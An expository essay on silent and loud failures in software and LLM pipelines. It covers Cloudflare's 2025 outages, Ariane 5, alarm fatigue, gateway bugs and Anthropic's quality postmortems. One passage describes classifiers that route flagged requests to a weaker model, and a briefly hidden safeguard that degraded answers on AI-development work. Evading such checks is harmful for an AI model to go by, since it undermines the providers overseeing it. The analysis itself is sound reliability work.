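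Putting a person in the chain doesn't guarantee a warning, so Norman's thought experiment is a bit generous to people. In a 1979 crash that Norman also describes, the first officer warned that the approach was too low and got no reply, because the captain was incapacitated and possibly already dead. The captain rarely replied anyway, so the silence seemed normal. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the approaches ended in a crash. Norman takes the 1979 case as evidence that feedback matters more than automation, which seems right.

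Norman doesn't recommend adding an alarm to every part either, because cockpits already had too many, each with its own threshold and many of them unreliable. Looking back on the paper years later, he wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it come to expect it to work.

### Defences that hide one another's faults

Nuclear and chemical plants have several layers of protection so that no single fault can cause an accident. The drawback, as Rasmussen pointed out in the 1989 conference paper *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, is that the plant often doesn't react visibly to a single fault. A driver in Paris at rush hour sees the result of a slip at once and corrects it, but a technician who leaves a standby pump switched off sees no effect. The longer the pump stays off, the more likely it is to be needed during that time.

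Rasmussen expected that reducing how long hidden faults last would improve safety more than making them rarer. We can test this with the two-route example. Suppose one route, in addition to its ordinary outages, breaks completely twice a year, and each time it takes 30 days before someone able to act knows (the detection delay).

| Breakdowns a year | Detection delay | Expected downtime a year |
|---|---|---|
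| None | | 53 minutes |
| 2 | 30 days | 15 hours |
| 1 | 30 days | 8 hours |
| 2 | 1 day | 81 minutes |

Halving the number of breakdowns would help exactly as much as halving the delay in noticing them, because only the product of the two matters. The delay is usually the better target because a team can cut it much further. A team can hardly make its provider thirty times more reliable, but it can build an alarm that goes off within a day. The silent phases in Wu's incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and Wu estimates that noticing such failures took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing them.

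*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) argues that defences decay because neglecting one of them has "no immediate, visible effect", so people under pressure to save money or effort gradually weaken them all. A team might let its backup provider's quota shrink, stop testing the backup route and mute its alerts, and each step would look sensible. On this view, the same pressure acts on every layer, so major accidents aren't coincidences of independent failures, and multiplying 1% by 1% doesn't give the chance that two layers fail together. Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from inquiries into disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Inquiries examine cases where defences failed, so they can't show how often defences decay in general.

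Layers can also fail together because of ordinary oversights. During a nine-hour outage in Wu's system, a quiet-hours filter suppressed the alerts, including those on the emergency channel. A second program logged a warning but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking that the service was working. Rasmussen's remedy is to make the remaining safety margin visible to the people who might use it up. For a pipeline, that could be a display of which routes have completed a real request in the past hour.

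### Backup code that rarely runs

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (Gabrielson, 2019) argues that even a well-maintained backup may not work when it is needed. It distinguishes failover, which repeats an operation on another copy of the same service, from fallback, which uses a different mechanism. By these definitions, sending a prompt to another company's model is fallback, although many programmers would call it failover.

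Around 2001, Amazon's website began to show shipping speeds beside its products. The data was in a supply-chain database that couldn't handle the site's traffic, so every web server cached the data. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. This took down the whole website and Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide, which depended on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds.

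Testing one server would not have revealed the fault, because it occurred only when many servers failed together. Gabrielson argues that such conditions are hard to reproduce, so bugs in backup code can go unnoticed for years and then appear when the system is already in trouble. A team could also use the backup all the time if it is as good as the main route, and a crisis is a bad time to switch to a worse one.

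*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes similar faults in gateways, programs that pass requests to several model providers. It catalogues five, three from public bug reports and two from the paper's own stress tests. In one of those tests, a gateway held conversation histories in shared memory and sent them to a backup model when the main one failed. It preserved context almost perfectly with five simultaneous conversations, but with 100, only about 28% kept their context. The gateway read a history, waited for the network and then wrote the history back, but other conversations changed the same memory while it waited. The backup model received fragments of other conversations and answered them, and every request returned status 200.

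This happened in the researchers' own test software with a simulated provider, so it shows how such a mix-up can arise but not how often it does. Another entry comes from LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. The program counted requests in progress to enforce a limit, but its code for handling provider errors could skip the step that lowered the count. The count rose unnoticed until it reached the limit, and the gateway then rejected every new request on that account, although none was in progress.

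Gabrielson's dilemma is less convincing for LLM pipelines than for databases. A weaker model's answer can be much better than no answer, and a team that rents its main model can't make the main route more reliable, as Amazon prefers. But running the backup all the time, another of Amazon's remedies, also works well for LLM pipelines. If the team in the earlier example sends 1% of its ordinary requests to the backup, its accuracy falls by only 0.15 percentage points. As long as somebody looks at the results, a team with a million requests a day gets 10,000 live tests of the backup daily.

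### When degrading prevents a collapse

Site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large services running, offers a good argument for graceful degradation despite the faults it can hide. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a group of servers that can handle 1,000 requests a second. When a neighbouring group fails, traffic rises to 1,200. Servers run out of memory and crash, the remaining servers get even more traffic, and the number of successful requests falls well below 1,000 a second. Returning to normal traffic doesn't end the collapse. If only a tenth of the servers in a service built for 10,000 requests a second are healthy, traffic may have to fall to about 1,000 before the rest can recover.

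A system avoids the collapse by rejecting some requests early or giving answers that take less computation. Google Search takes the second approach under heavy load by favouring higher-ranked pages, with some loss of accuracy, according to Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation*.

Retries can make an overload worse, even though they look like the mildest form of degradation. In the other stress test by Pandey and Singh, 100 agents ran into a brief provider error and all retried after the same fixed interval. They hit the provider's rate limit together each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. The usual fix is to wait longer after each attempt and add a random delay.

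Amazon and Google disagree less than they seem to, because they have different kinds of backup in mind. Amazon's argument against fallback assumes a backup that is rarely used and adds load. In its outage, the backup put more load on the database than the main route did. Google's degraded modes reduce load, and its engineers recommend exercising them by regularly running a few servers near overload, because code nobody uses often doesn't work. They also recommend alerting someone when too many servers enter the degraded mode. AWS itself recommends graceful degradation on the same page where it advises against fallback in general.

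Both sides, though, mostly have in mind degraded results that are harmless or visibly incomplete. One of AWS's examples is a shop's landing page that draws on several systems and still shows everything else when one of them fails. The customer sees less, but nothing on the page is false. When a weaker model takes over, nothing looks missing, because its answers have the usual length and tone. Google's argument therefore supports keeping a smaller model ready for an overload, but not trusting its answers as much as the main model's.

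### Disclosed and undisclosed switches

Marking the backup's answers partly offsets the errors added by the switch, because reviewers can check those answers first. In the earlier example, when 30% of requests go to the backup, 100 answers contain 9.5 errors on average, with six among the backup's 30 answers and 3.5 among the main route's 70. A reviewer who can check only 30 answers, and who recognises every error in them, would find six errors on average by checking the marked answers, compared with about three by choosing answers at random.

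The program in Wu's system wrote "llm": true in its status file whether the model or a text filter had put together the weekly review, so anyone counting model-written reviews would have got 100% every week. If the program had recorded which one had run, the operator could have spotted the switch to the filter without judging the text. Wu found six faults in this one job, each of which made the others harder to see.

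A customer can't add such a mark when the switch happens inside a provider's service. Pandey and Singh searched the public bug reports of three gateways and found no case of changed model behaviour, such as a provider quietly substituting a smaller model, that they could document well enough for their catalogue. They count this absence as a finding, but it is weak evidence that such changes are rare. They included only faults with a known mechanism, and outsiders can't see how a closed service works.

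Some switches are deliberate and documented. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by collecting its output). A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. In its launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened and said it affected under 5% of sessions on average.

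According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, its apps now show a notice when they switch models and label the response with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. Without the notice, users would have trouble guessing that a switch had occurred, because text they didn't type, such as a file or search result, can trigger it. Disclosure also lets users choose between a weaker answer and no answer, since they can turn switching off and have a flagged request pause the conversation instead.

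Anthropic at first handled requests for work on developing frontier language models differently. The system card (the safety document published with the model) stated that the safeguards for these requests "will not be visible to the user", as Silicon Canals reported. Fable 5 would still answer, but with interventions that limited its effectiveness, on an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic had disclosed the practice but not the individual cases. A researcher who had read the card knew that some answers might be deliberately weakened, but couldn't tell those from ordinary mistakes. One who hadn't read it might have blamed the model or their own code. The effect was tiny on average but concentrated in one small profession.

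One argument for hiding a safeguard is that a visible block shows people who want to evade it which requests trigger it. But people whom the classifier flags by mistake get a worse answer without being told, which for them is a silent failure. Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers objected within hours of the release and that Anthropic reversed the policy. A spokesperson told Fortune that flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8". The help page now lists a narrow set of these tasks among the visible fallbacks.

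A notice also has to get through every layer of software between the model and the person. Anthropic leaves automatic switching off by default for API users, so a blocked request returns the success status 200 with a stop reason. A company that turns switching on has to pass the notice to its own customers, or they won't know which model answered them. If the shop's sorting program ran on Fable 5, it would file a blocked message under "no complaint".

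## Is it safer to fail loudly?

Graceful degradation keeps a service running, but it often hides the fault. Many engineers instead recommend failing fast, which means that a program that detects an error should stop at once and let people know. A program that failed fast would have stopped at the unfinished reply instead of filing the kettle complaint under "no complaint". In some other systems, though, stopping has done more harm than the original error would have.

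### From fault-tolerant computers to everyday code

*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) applied the idea to software at Tandem, which made fault-tolerant computers. A fail-fast process (a running program) either works correctly or detects the fault, signals it and stops. It checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures as it runs, so an error has little time to spread.

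Gray separates reliability, which means not doing the wrong thing, from availability, which means doing the right thing on time. A process that stops at every fault may be reliable but is often unavailable. Tandem therefore ran processes in pairs, so that when one stopped, the other could take over within milliseconds and retry the operation. Gray expected the retry to work because most faults left in mature software depend on temporary conditions, such as a full disk or two operations colliding. Error logs from several dozen systems showed 132 software faults, and the second process also failed in only one of those cases.

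That result supports stopping when a second process is ready to take over. It gives less support for stopping when there is no second process, or for stopping in new code, which still contains bugs that occur every time. A second copy of the shop's program would hit the same reply cap.

Shore's *Fail Fast* (2004) recommends failing loudly for software in general. Shore argues that programs which work around errors fail "in mysterious ways later on", while those that fail immediately and visibly end up with fewer defects. Much of the benefit comes during development, when a crash close to the mistake makes the mistake easy to find.

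In an exchange Shore published as *Fail Fast and User Interaction*, a reader objected that software can fail too fast. If a settings file lacks five entries and the program stops at the first gap, the user has to fix the file and restart the program five times. The reader wanted the program to report all such failures together. That seems right, and it fits Shore's principle well enough, since the program can check the whole file before it stops.

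*Fail Fast, Fail Often* argues that in layered software, a function that copies a file should have clearly defined failures and report them to the layer above, rather than silently retry for an hour. Hidden retries also multiply across layers. If each of three layers makes up to four attempts, one request can turn into 64.

### The argument in premises

The argument for failing loudly has four premises:

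1. People find a failure sooner if the program signals it.
2. The sooner they find it, the less harm it does.
3. Stopping does less harm than continuing with the error.
4. The signal reaches someone who can act on it.

Of the four premises, only the one about stopping supports stopping a program when it fails. The other three support signaling the failure, which a program can do while it keeps running. Fail-fast design both signals the failure and stops the program, so people who agree that a program should signal its failures can still disagree about whether it should stop.

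### One bad file, two kinds of failure

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, one faulty file caused a loud failure in one part of that network and a quiet failure in another. Prince (2025) explains how in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*.

One of Cloudflare's services uses a machine-learning model to give each request a bot score, which customers can use to block automated visitors. The model reads a file that lists the features (traits of a request) it should consider. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for at most 200. That day, a change to database permissions made the query that builds the file return duplicate rows, which pushed the list past 200.

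Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy engine, the program that handles each request, to a new one. Both engines received the file. The new engine hit the limit and crashed, so visitors got an error page. The old engine gave no error, but it assigned every request a bot score of zero.

Cloudflare's bot scores run from 1, almost certainly a bot, to 99, almost certainly a person. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, zero means that the system did not evaluate the request. A good parser should have a separate value for "unknown", as this one did, but zero is below all the real scores, so a rule that blocks every score below 30 also blocks unevaluated requests as if they came from bots. Customers with rules like that turned away large numbers of human visitors, while customers who didn't use the score in their rules were unaffected.

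The crash was much easier to notice than the zero scores. Visitors saw an error page that showed the fault was in Cloudflare's network, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors. Prince doesn't report that the zero scores set off any alarm. A person blocked as a bot will probably complain to the website, if they complain at all, and the website's owner will see a rule that appears to be working.

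The crash also did more harm, because it shut out visitors whether or not a site had rules about bots. During the outage, engineers switched two internal services back to the old engine, where the same fault had smaller effects.

The loud failure also helped the customers on the old engine, because the crash drew attention to the file, and replacing the file repaired both engines. If every customer had still been on the old engine, the zeros might have lasted longer. Nobody can tell how much longer, because the owners of a site that suddenly blocks most of its visitors eventually hear about it.

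### A fast alarm and a slow repair

An alarm can alert people to a failure without showing its cause. Cloudflare's first alarm came at 11:31, and most traffic recovered only at 14:30. The team initially suspected an attack. The network kept recovering and failing again because the system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and the result was bad only when the query ran on an updated part of the database. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time. The crashes also triggered debugging tools that used enough computing power to slow the network's responses.

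The crash message didn't help much either. It showed that the code had called a function named "unwrap" on an error value, but it didn't include the file or the limit of 200. A message such as "feature file has too many entries" would have identified the cause.

Cloudflare caused a second outage on 5 December when it switched off an internal testing tool. The change led the old engine to look up a value that no longer existed, and it returned errors on sites that accounted for about 28% of the company's traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). The new engine was unaffected this time. Automatic alerts again worked within three minutes, but this outage lasted only 25 minutes. The repair was probably faster because the engineers had just made the change themselves and knew what to undo.

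The objection is right that failing loudly shortens only the first part of an outage, the time before anyone notices it. The team still has to find the cause afterwards. But that first part can be very long when a failure is silent, as with the 60 days in Wu's system.

Earlier discovery reduces harm that builds up. If an agent issues a hundred wrong refunds a day, finding the failure a day earlier prevents a hundred of them. Earlier discovery helps much less when the harm is complete as soon as it happens. If an agent deletes a customer's records, an alarm one second later helps little more than an alarm the next day, unless there is a copy to restore. For irreversible actions, the check has to run before the action and be able to prevent it.

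### When stopping was the fatal step

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is the best-known case against stopping on an error. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) presents the inquiry board's findings.

Two identical guidance units, one active and one on standby, measured Ariane 5's movements. Both ran software from the earlier Ariane 4, including a routine that aligned the unit before launch. The routine had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds. One of its values depended on horizontal speed, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5. The software tried to convert this value into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too large, so the conversion raised an exception.

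The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning was wrong for the horizontal value.

The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing the details and shutting down the processor. An error in an unnecessary calculation therefore shut down the standby unit and, less than a tenth of a second later, the active unit, although both were healthy and needed. The board concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal".

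The specification's design is meant for random hardware faults, and it makes sense for those because two units rarely break at the same instant. But a design error is present in both units. Gray had made the same point eleven years earlier about identical programs running in step, which execute the same bug and fail in the same way.

The board recommended that no sensor should stop sending "best effort data". It also advised engineers to confine an exception to the task that raised it. In this case, that would have meant abandoning the alignment routine and continuing to measure the rocket's position.

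Best-effort data still needs a label showing what it is. After the active unit shut down, it sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer then swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had never occurred. The board judged that reading the pattern correctly would not have saved the mission, because the loss of both units had already doomed it. The notes job in Wu's system had the same kind of fault, with error messages arriving in place of data.

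Ariane 5 shows that whether it is safe to stop depends on what happens next. If the shop's program stops, messages wait in a queue where staff can read them, but a rocket in flight can't wait for help. The same shutdown would have been useful in a ground test, where it would have delayed the launch but saved the rocket. The board found that a test with Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have exposed the fault.

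An agent that stops halfway through a job can also cause errors. If it issues a refund and halts before recording the payment, whoever restarts it may pay the customer twice. Gray's remedy is the transaction, a group of steps that take effect together or not at all. If the process stops partway, the system undoes the partial work and starts again from the original request. This works for database entries but not for emails, so an agent should send emails last.

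### Too many alarms

An alarm helps only if somebody responds, and hospitals have a lot of experience with alarms that staff ignore. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms and found that 88.8% were false.

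Drew and colleagues describe a patient's death that the press reported in 2010. The patient's monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the heart stopped, but none of the staff on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. The failure was silent by the definition used here, even though the alarms sounded.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied on-screen alerts to 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given one. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 30% of reminders would accept 21% with one more per visit and about 15% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an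 earlier one for the same patient.

Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time, so alerts didn't seem to become less effective with age alone. The study compared clinicians without assigning them different numbers of alerts, so differences in their patients may explain part of the result. Ancker and colleagues also cite an influential review that found no link between the number of alerts and how often clinicians dismissed them.

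High dismissal rates are weaker evidence of fatigue than they seem. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study in which doctors overrode 2,280 of 2,455 alerts, or 93%. Many of those overrides may have been correct, because doctors should ignore pointless alerts. The danger is that, out of habit, they will also ignore the few alerts that matter.

The remedy is to send fewer alarms. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where doctors got an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number by 75%, and doctors accepted more of those that remained. If the redesign kept all the significant alerts, they rose from about one in twelve of all alerts to about one in three.

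If every unreadable reply triggered an alarm, a pipeline with a million requests a day and 2% of replies unreadable would send 20,000 alarms a day. The team would learn more from one alarm when the rate rises from 2% to 3%. That alarm also needs a named recipient and enough detail to act on, which Wu's "HTTP 502" message lacked.

### Errors that the program cannot detect

A system can't report an error that it doesn't detect. Gray's process stops only if one of its checks fails. The database query that grouped sales by billing account would pass every check a programmer is likely to write, so designing the system to fail loudly wouldn't expose the mistake.

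A program that stopped whenever a reply broke one of the learned rules in *Outcome Monitors* would also have let through most corruptions in plausible text. A system that fails loudly can even make such errors harder to find if its operators start to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong. A team can test how reliable the alarms are by planting known errors and counting how many trigger one.

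### A rule for when to stop

Suppose a program has detected a fault that affects some of its results, and its designer must decide in advance whether it should stop or continue quietly. Let w be the number of wrong results a day, h the harm from each one, and T the detection delay in days if the program continues. Let S be the cost of stopping. Continuing costs w × h × T, so stopping is cheaper when

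w × h × T > S, or T > S / (w × h)

With 100 wrong results a day at $5 each, continuing costs $500 a day. If stopping costs $4,000, stopping is the better choice once the delay exceeds eight days ($4,000 / $500).

If the team will have to shut the service down for repairs anyway, S should include only the extra cost of stopping now, without warning, rather than at a convenient time. That makes S smaller and stopping now more attractive.

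T should be the average delay before the team finds the fault, which can be far longer than the typical delay. If the team would find nine out of ten such faults after one day and the tenth after 120 days, the average is 12.9 days. Stopping then does less harm on average, even though continuing would do less harm nine times out of ten.

False alarms weaken the case for stopping. If only one stop in ten reveals a real fault, and a false stop does as much harm as a real one, stopping is worthwhile only if the delay exceeds 80 days. A team whose checks are as unreliable as the heart monitors should probably improve them before letting them halt anything.

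The rule so far compares stopping with continuing in silence. The program could also continue and raise an alarm. Suppose someone acts on the alarm within a day with probability a, and otherwise nobody notices for 30 days. The expected cost is

$500 × [a × 1 + (1 − a) × 30]

This is $1,950 if a is 90% and $7,750 if a is 50%. It equals the $4,000 cost of stopping when a is about 76%, so in this example an alarm is better than a crash only if people answer it more often than that.

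### A chatbot, a triage tool and a safety filter

The same rule leads to very different results for different products. The numbers below are invented, and money is a crude measure of injury, but the comparison shows which quantities matter.

| System | Wrong results a day | Harm from each | Cost of stopping | Stopping is cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that suggests recipes | 100 | $0.10 | $4,000 | 400 days |
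| Medical triage tool, with nurses who can take over | 2 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 6 hours |
| Medical triage tool, with nobody to take over | 2 | $10,000 | $400,000 | 20 days |

A dull or slightly wrong recipe does little harm, so the chatbot should keep running unless the fault could make it dangerous, such as by affecting its allergy warnings.

A triage tool decides how urgently each patient needs care. If it shows signs of a fault while nurses are on duty, it should stop almost at once and hand the patients over to them. If it is the only service open at night, stopping leaves every patient without an assessment, including those it would have assessed correctly despite the fault. It might do better to keep running, raise an alarm and treat uncertain cases as urgent. A clinic can also make stopping less harmful by paying for a nurse on call.

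For a safety filter, the choice is between failing open, which lets unchecked items through, and failing closed, which holds them back. Both choices cost more the longer the failure lasts. Let p be the share of items that are unsafe, H the harm from letting an unsafe one through, and C the cost of holding a harmless one. Over the same period, failing closed is cheaper if p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means

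p > C / (C + H)

If H is $1,000 and C is $0.50, failing closed is cheaper when more than about one item in 2,000 is unsafe.

But the two failures are unlikely to last equally long, because people soon notice that their messages aren't arriving, while nobody notices a missing check. Suppose the filter handles 10,000 messages a day, of which one is unsafe. Failing open then costs $1,000 a day and failing closed about $5,000. A filter that fails closed costs about $420 if the team learns of it within two hours, whereas one that fails open costs $30,000 if it goes unnoticed for 30 days.

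Engineers sometimes shorten this to "closed for checks, open for conveniences", which is a reasonable starting point but has exceptions. A payment check should hold the payment when it can't run, and a failed product recommendation shouldn't block a purchase. Cloudflare's bot score is also a check, but after the outage the company decided it should fail open, because a day with more bots does less harm to most websites than an hour without visitors. A company that sells concert tickets might well prefer that it fail closed.

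### Between stopping and carrying on

Stopping the whole program is the most drastic way of failing loudly, and several designs get most of the benefit at a lower cost.

The program can withhold only the affected value and deliver the rest. The shop's program can do this by labeling a single message "unknown". SilentGuard did this with counts, which worked much better than warning the agent. This requires knowing which values the fault has affected. A corrupted order record, for example, may spoil the refund, the delivery date and the letter to the customer.

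The program can also continue and mark its output as doubtful. This suits results that are still useful when slightly wrong, provided the mark reaches the person or program using them. Cloudflare's zero was a mark of this kind, but its customers' rules treated it as a low score. A separate "not scored" field would have been safer than a special number, because a rule that compares scores couldn't have treated it that way.

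Another approach is to let a small part crash. Gray divided software into processes that share no memory, so that one could stop without damaging the others. In an LLM pipeline, each customer's message can be a separate job. If one job crashes, the program sets it aside for a person and moves on to the next. The program also needs a limit on consecutive crashes, at which it alerts someone, because a single fault could crash 5,000 jobs in a row.

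### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare's December 2025 plan, *Code Orange* (2025), identifies two places where a better response would have kept traffic flowing. The code that read the oversized file could have used checked default values, and the proxy engine could have let requests through when the bot module failed. Cloudflare had already called for "fail-open" handling in a list of repairs published on the day of the second outage, and said that some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

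In the completed design, which Cloudflare described in 2026, the system rejects an unreadable new configuration and keeps using the last good one, an approach the company calls "fail stale". If no good copy exists, the system fails open where reduced service is better than none, as with bot scores, and fails closed otherwise.

The company also banned the "unwrap" call outside tests and build scripts, and uses AI reviewers to enforce its coding rules. But removing a crash is an improvement only if something better replaces it. If a programmer replaces "unwrap" with code that returns zero without marking it as an error, the program will fail silently, as the old engine did, instead of crashing like the new one.

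Using an old configuration can also cause a silent failure. Cloudflare updates its bot model every few minutes because bots change their behaviour. If the system rejected every new configuration file for a month, traffic would flow normally while its bot scores slowly became less accurate. Under the first version of the plan, the system would log these errors, but perhaps nobody would read the log. An alarm that goes off when the configuration gets too old would be an easy fix.

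Gradual rollout is probably the most useful change. Before the outages, configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds. Most now go to a small share of traffic first, and the system reverses them automatically if its measurements get worse. Some services also run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and free customers get changes first.

Stopping a faulty change costs much less when it has reached only a small share of traffic. In the earlier example, stopping it at 1% of traffic would cost $40 instead of $4,000. If it continued unnoticed, it would reach everyone and cost $500 a day. Stopping is therefore the better choice if the fault would otherwise go unnoticed for more than about two hours.

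The automatic reversal still needs a signal, and each team at Cloudflare defines which measurements indicate a failed rollout. A monitor that counts error pages would catch the new engine's crash in the first 1% of traffic. It would miss the old engine's zeros, because those requests produced no errors, and the rollout would continue to everyone. To catch the zeros, the team would have to monitor the scores themselves and, for instance, halt the rollout if the share of zeros suddenly jumps.

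## How hidden faults in live AI services were found

Anthropic tries out changes on a small share of its traffic before releasing them to everyone. In August 2025, three faults got past that stage and made its Claude models' answers worse for weeks. Anthropic's own tests didn't show the damage, and the company began to investigate because users kept complaining. Its *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains the causes and the repairs.

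### Misrouted requests, corrupted text and a lost word

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up those servers for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once, and they gave worse answers to ordinary short requests. Anthropic didn't explain why in its postmortem. At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced load sent many more short requests to those servers. The share of affected requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

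About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The fault initially affected 0.8% of requests. If errors had occurred at random at that rate, a user who sent 500 messages would have had a 98% chance of at least one. But the router was "sticky" and kept sending misdirected users to the same wrong servers, so the fault probably affected fewer people than random errors would have, while giving each of them a long run of bad answers. This comparison is rough because the error rate changed and some of these people used other models.

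The corrupted text had a different cause. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation on those servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Engineers withdrew the setting on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to their release process, which should catch stray Thai text but probably not a missing bracket in code.

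The hardest fault to diagnose could remove the most probable next token from the model's options. Claude draws only from the most probable tokens, counting down from the top until their probabilities add up to, say, 99%. This requires sorting the tokens by probability, and exact sorting is slow because the model is spread over dozens of chips. Anthropic therefore used a shortcut called approximate top-k to find the highest values quickly. The shortcut was supposed to make mistakes only among improbable tokens, where they hardly matter, but under certain conditions it returned completely wrong results. After writing "The capital of France is", for example, the model might have to continue without "Paris" as an option.

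An earlier workaround had hidden this bug for eight months. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished, even at a setting where the model should always choose it. They deployed the workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.7515, which the 16-bit format rounds to 0.7500. If one step finds the maximum in 32 bits and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value reaches that maximum, the top token is dropped.

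In late August 2025, the team fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which seemed no longer necessary. According to Anthropic, the workaround had also been hiding the bug in approximate top-k, which now began to affect users. The bug appeared and disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and matched it to complaints about Opus 3. They never reproduced it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. Anthropic then switched to exact sorting, which it found was no longer prohibitively slow.

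### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements and spot checks. The scores were too noisy to reveal a routing error that affected 0.8% of requests. If a misrouted request failed 20 percentage points more often than usual, the overall success rate would have fallen by only 0.16 points, and detecting a change that small takes a very large number of trials.

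Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes one broken line may see a test fail and fix the line. An evaluation that grades only the final program then records a success, even though the user waited longer and paid for more tokens.

Users' complaints contained the missing evidence, but they were hard to interpret because the faults overlapped in time and produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a customer on Google's cloud could honestly report no problems. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the team didn't immediately connect the increase with a load-balancing change that looked routine.

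Privacy rules slowed the work. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's admission that this prevents engineers from examining "the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs". The restriction is worth having, but it may leave the company unable to examine a bad answer that no user reports.

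After finding some causes, the investigators still did not know the full extent of the faults. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a running incident log, listed two faults as resolved. Three days later, the company added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

Anthropic responded by making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the "apparent absence of unit tests", small automatic tests of single pieces of code. He had a point, because a program can check, without judging the quality of any answer, that the most probable token is always among those kept. But a unit test runs code in isolation, and this bug depended on what ran around that code, so the test might have passed.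 Checking the same condition on a sample of live requests would have been more reliable.

### A second postmortem, seven months later

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the harness and its settings. The models and the API were unaffected.

The longest-lasting change was deliberate. Users can set how much effort Claude puts into reasoning, and on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster on most tasks. A message in the program told users about the change, but most kept the new default, and users began to report that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.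 It had seen the loss in quality in its tests and judged it acceptable, but a small average loss may have been a large one for people with difficult tasks.

The next change contained a real bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model has access to the reasons for its earlier edits. To save computation, the service caches recent conversations, but it discards the cached copy if the user is away for long, so someone who came back after more than an hour had to wait while the service processed the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to shorten that wait by clearing old reasoning once, when the user returned.

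From 26 March, the program instead cleared Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Each request set the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If a user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The clearing also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowance unusually fast.

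The bug got through several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program, automated verification and use by the company's own staff. To expose it, a test had to leave a session idle for an hour and then continue for several turns. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

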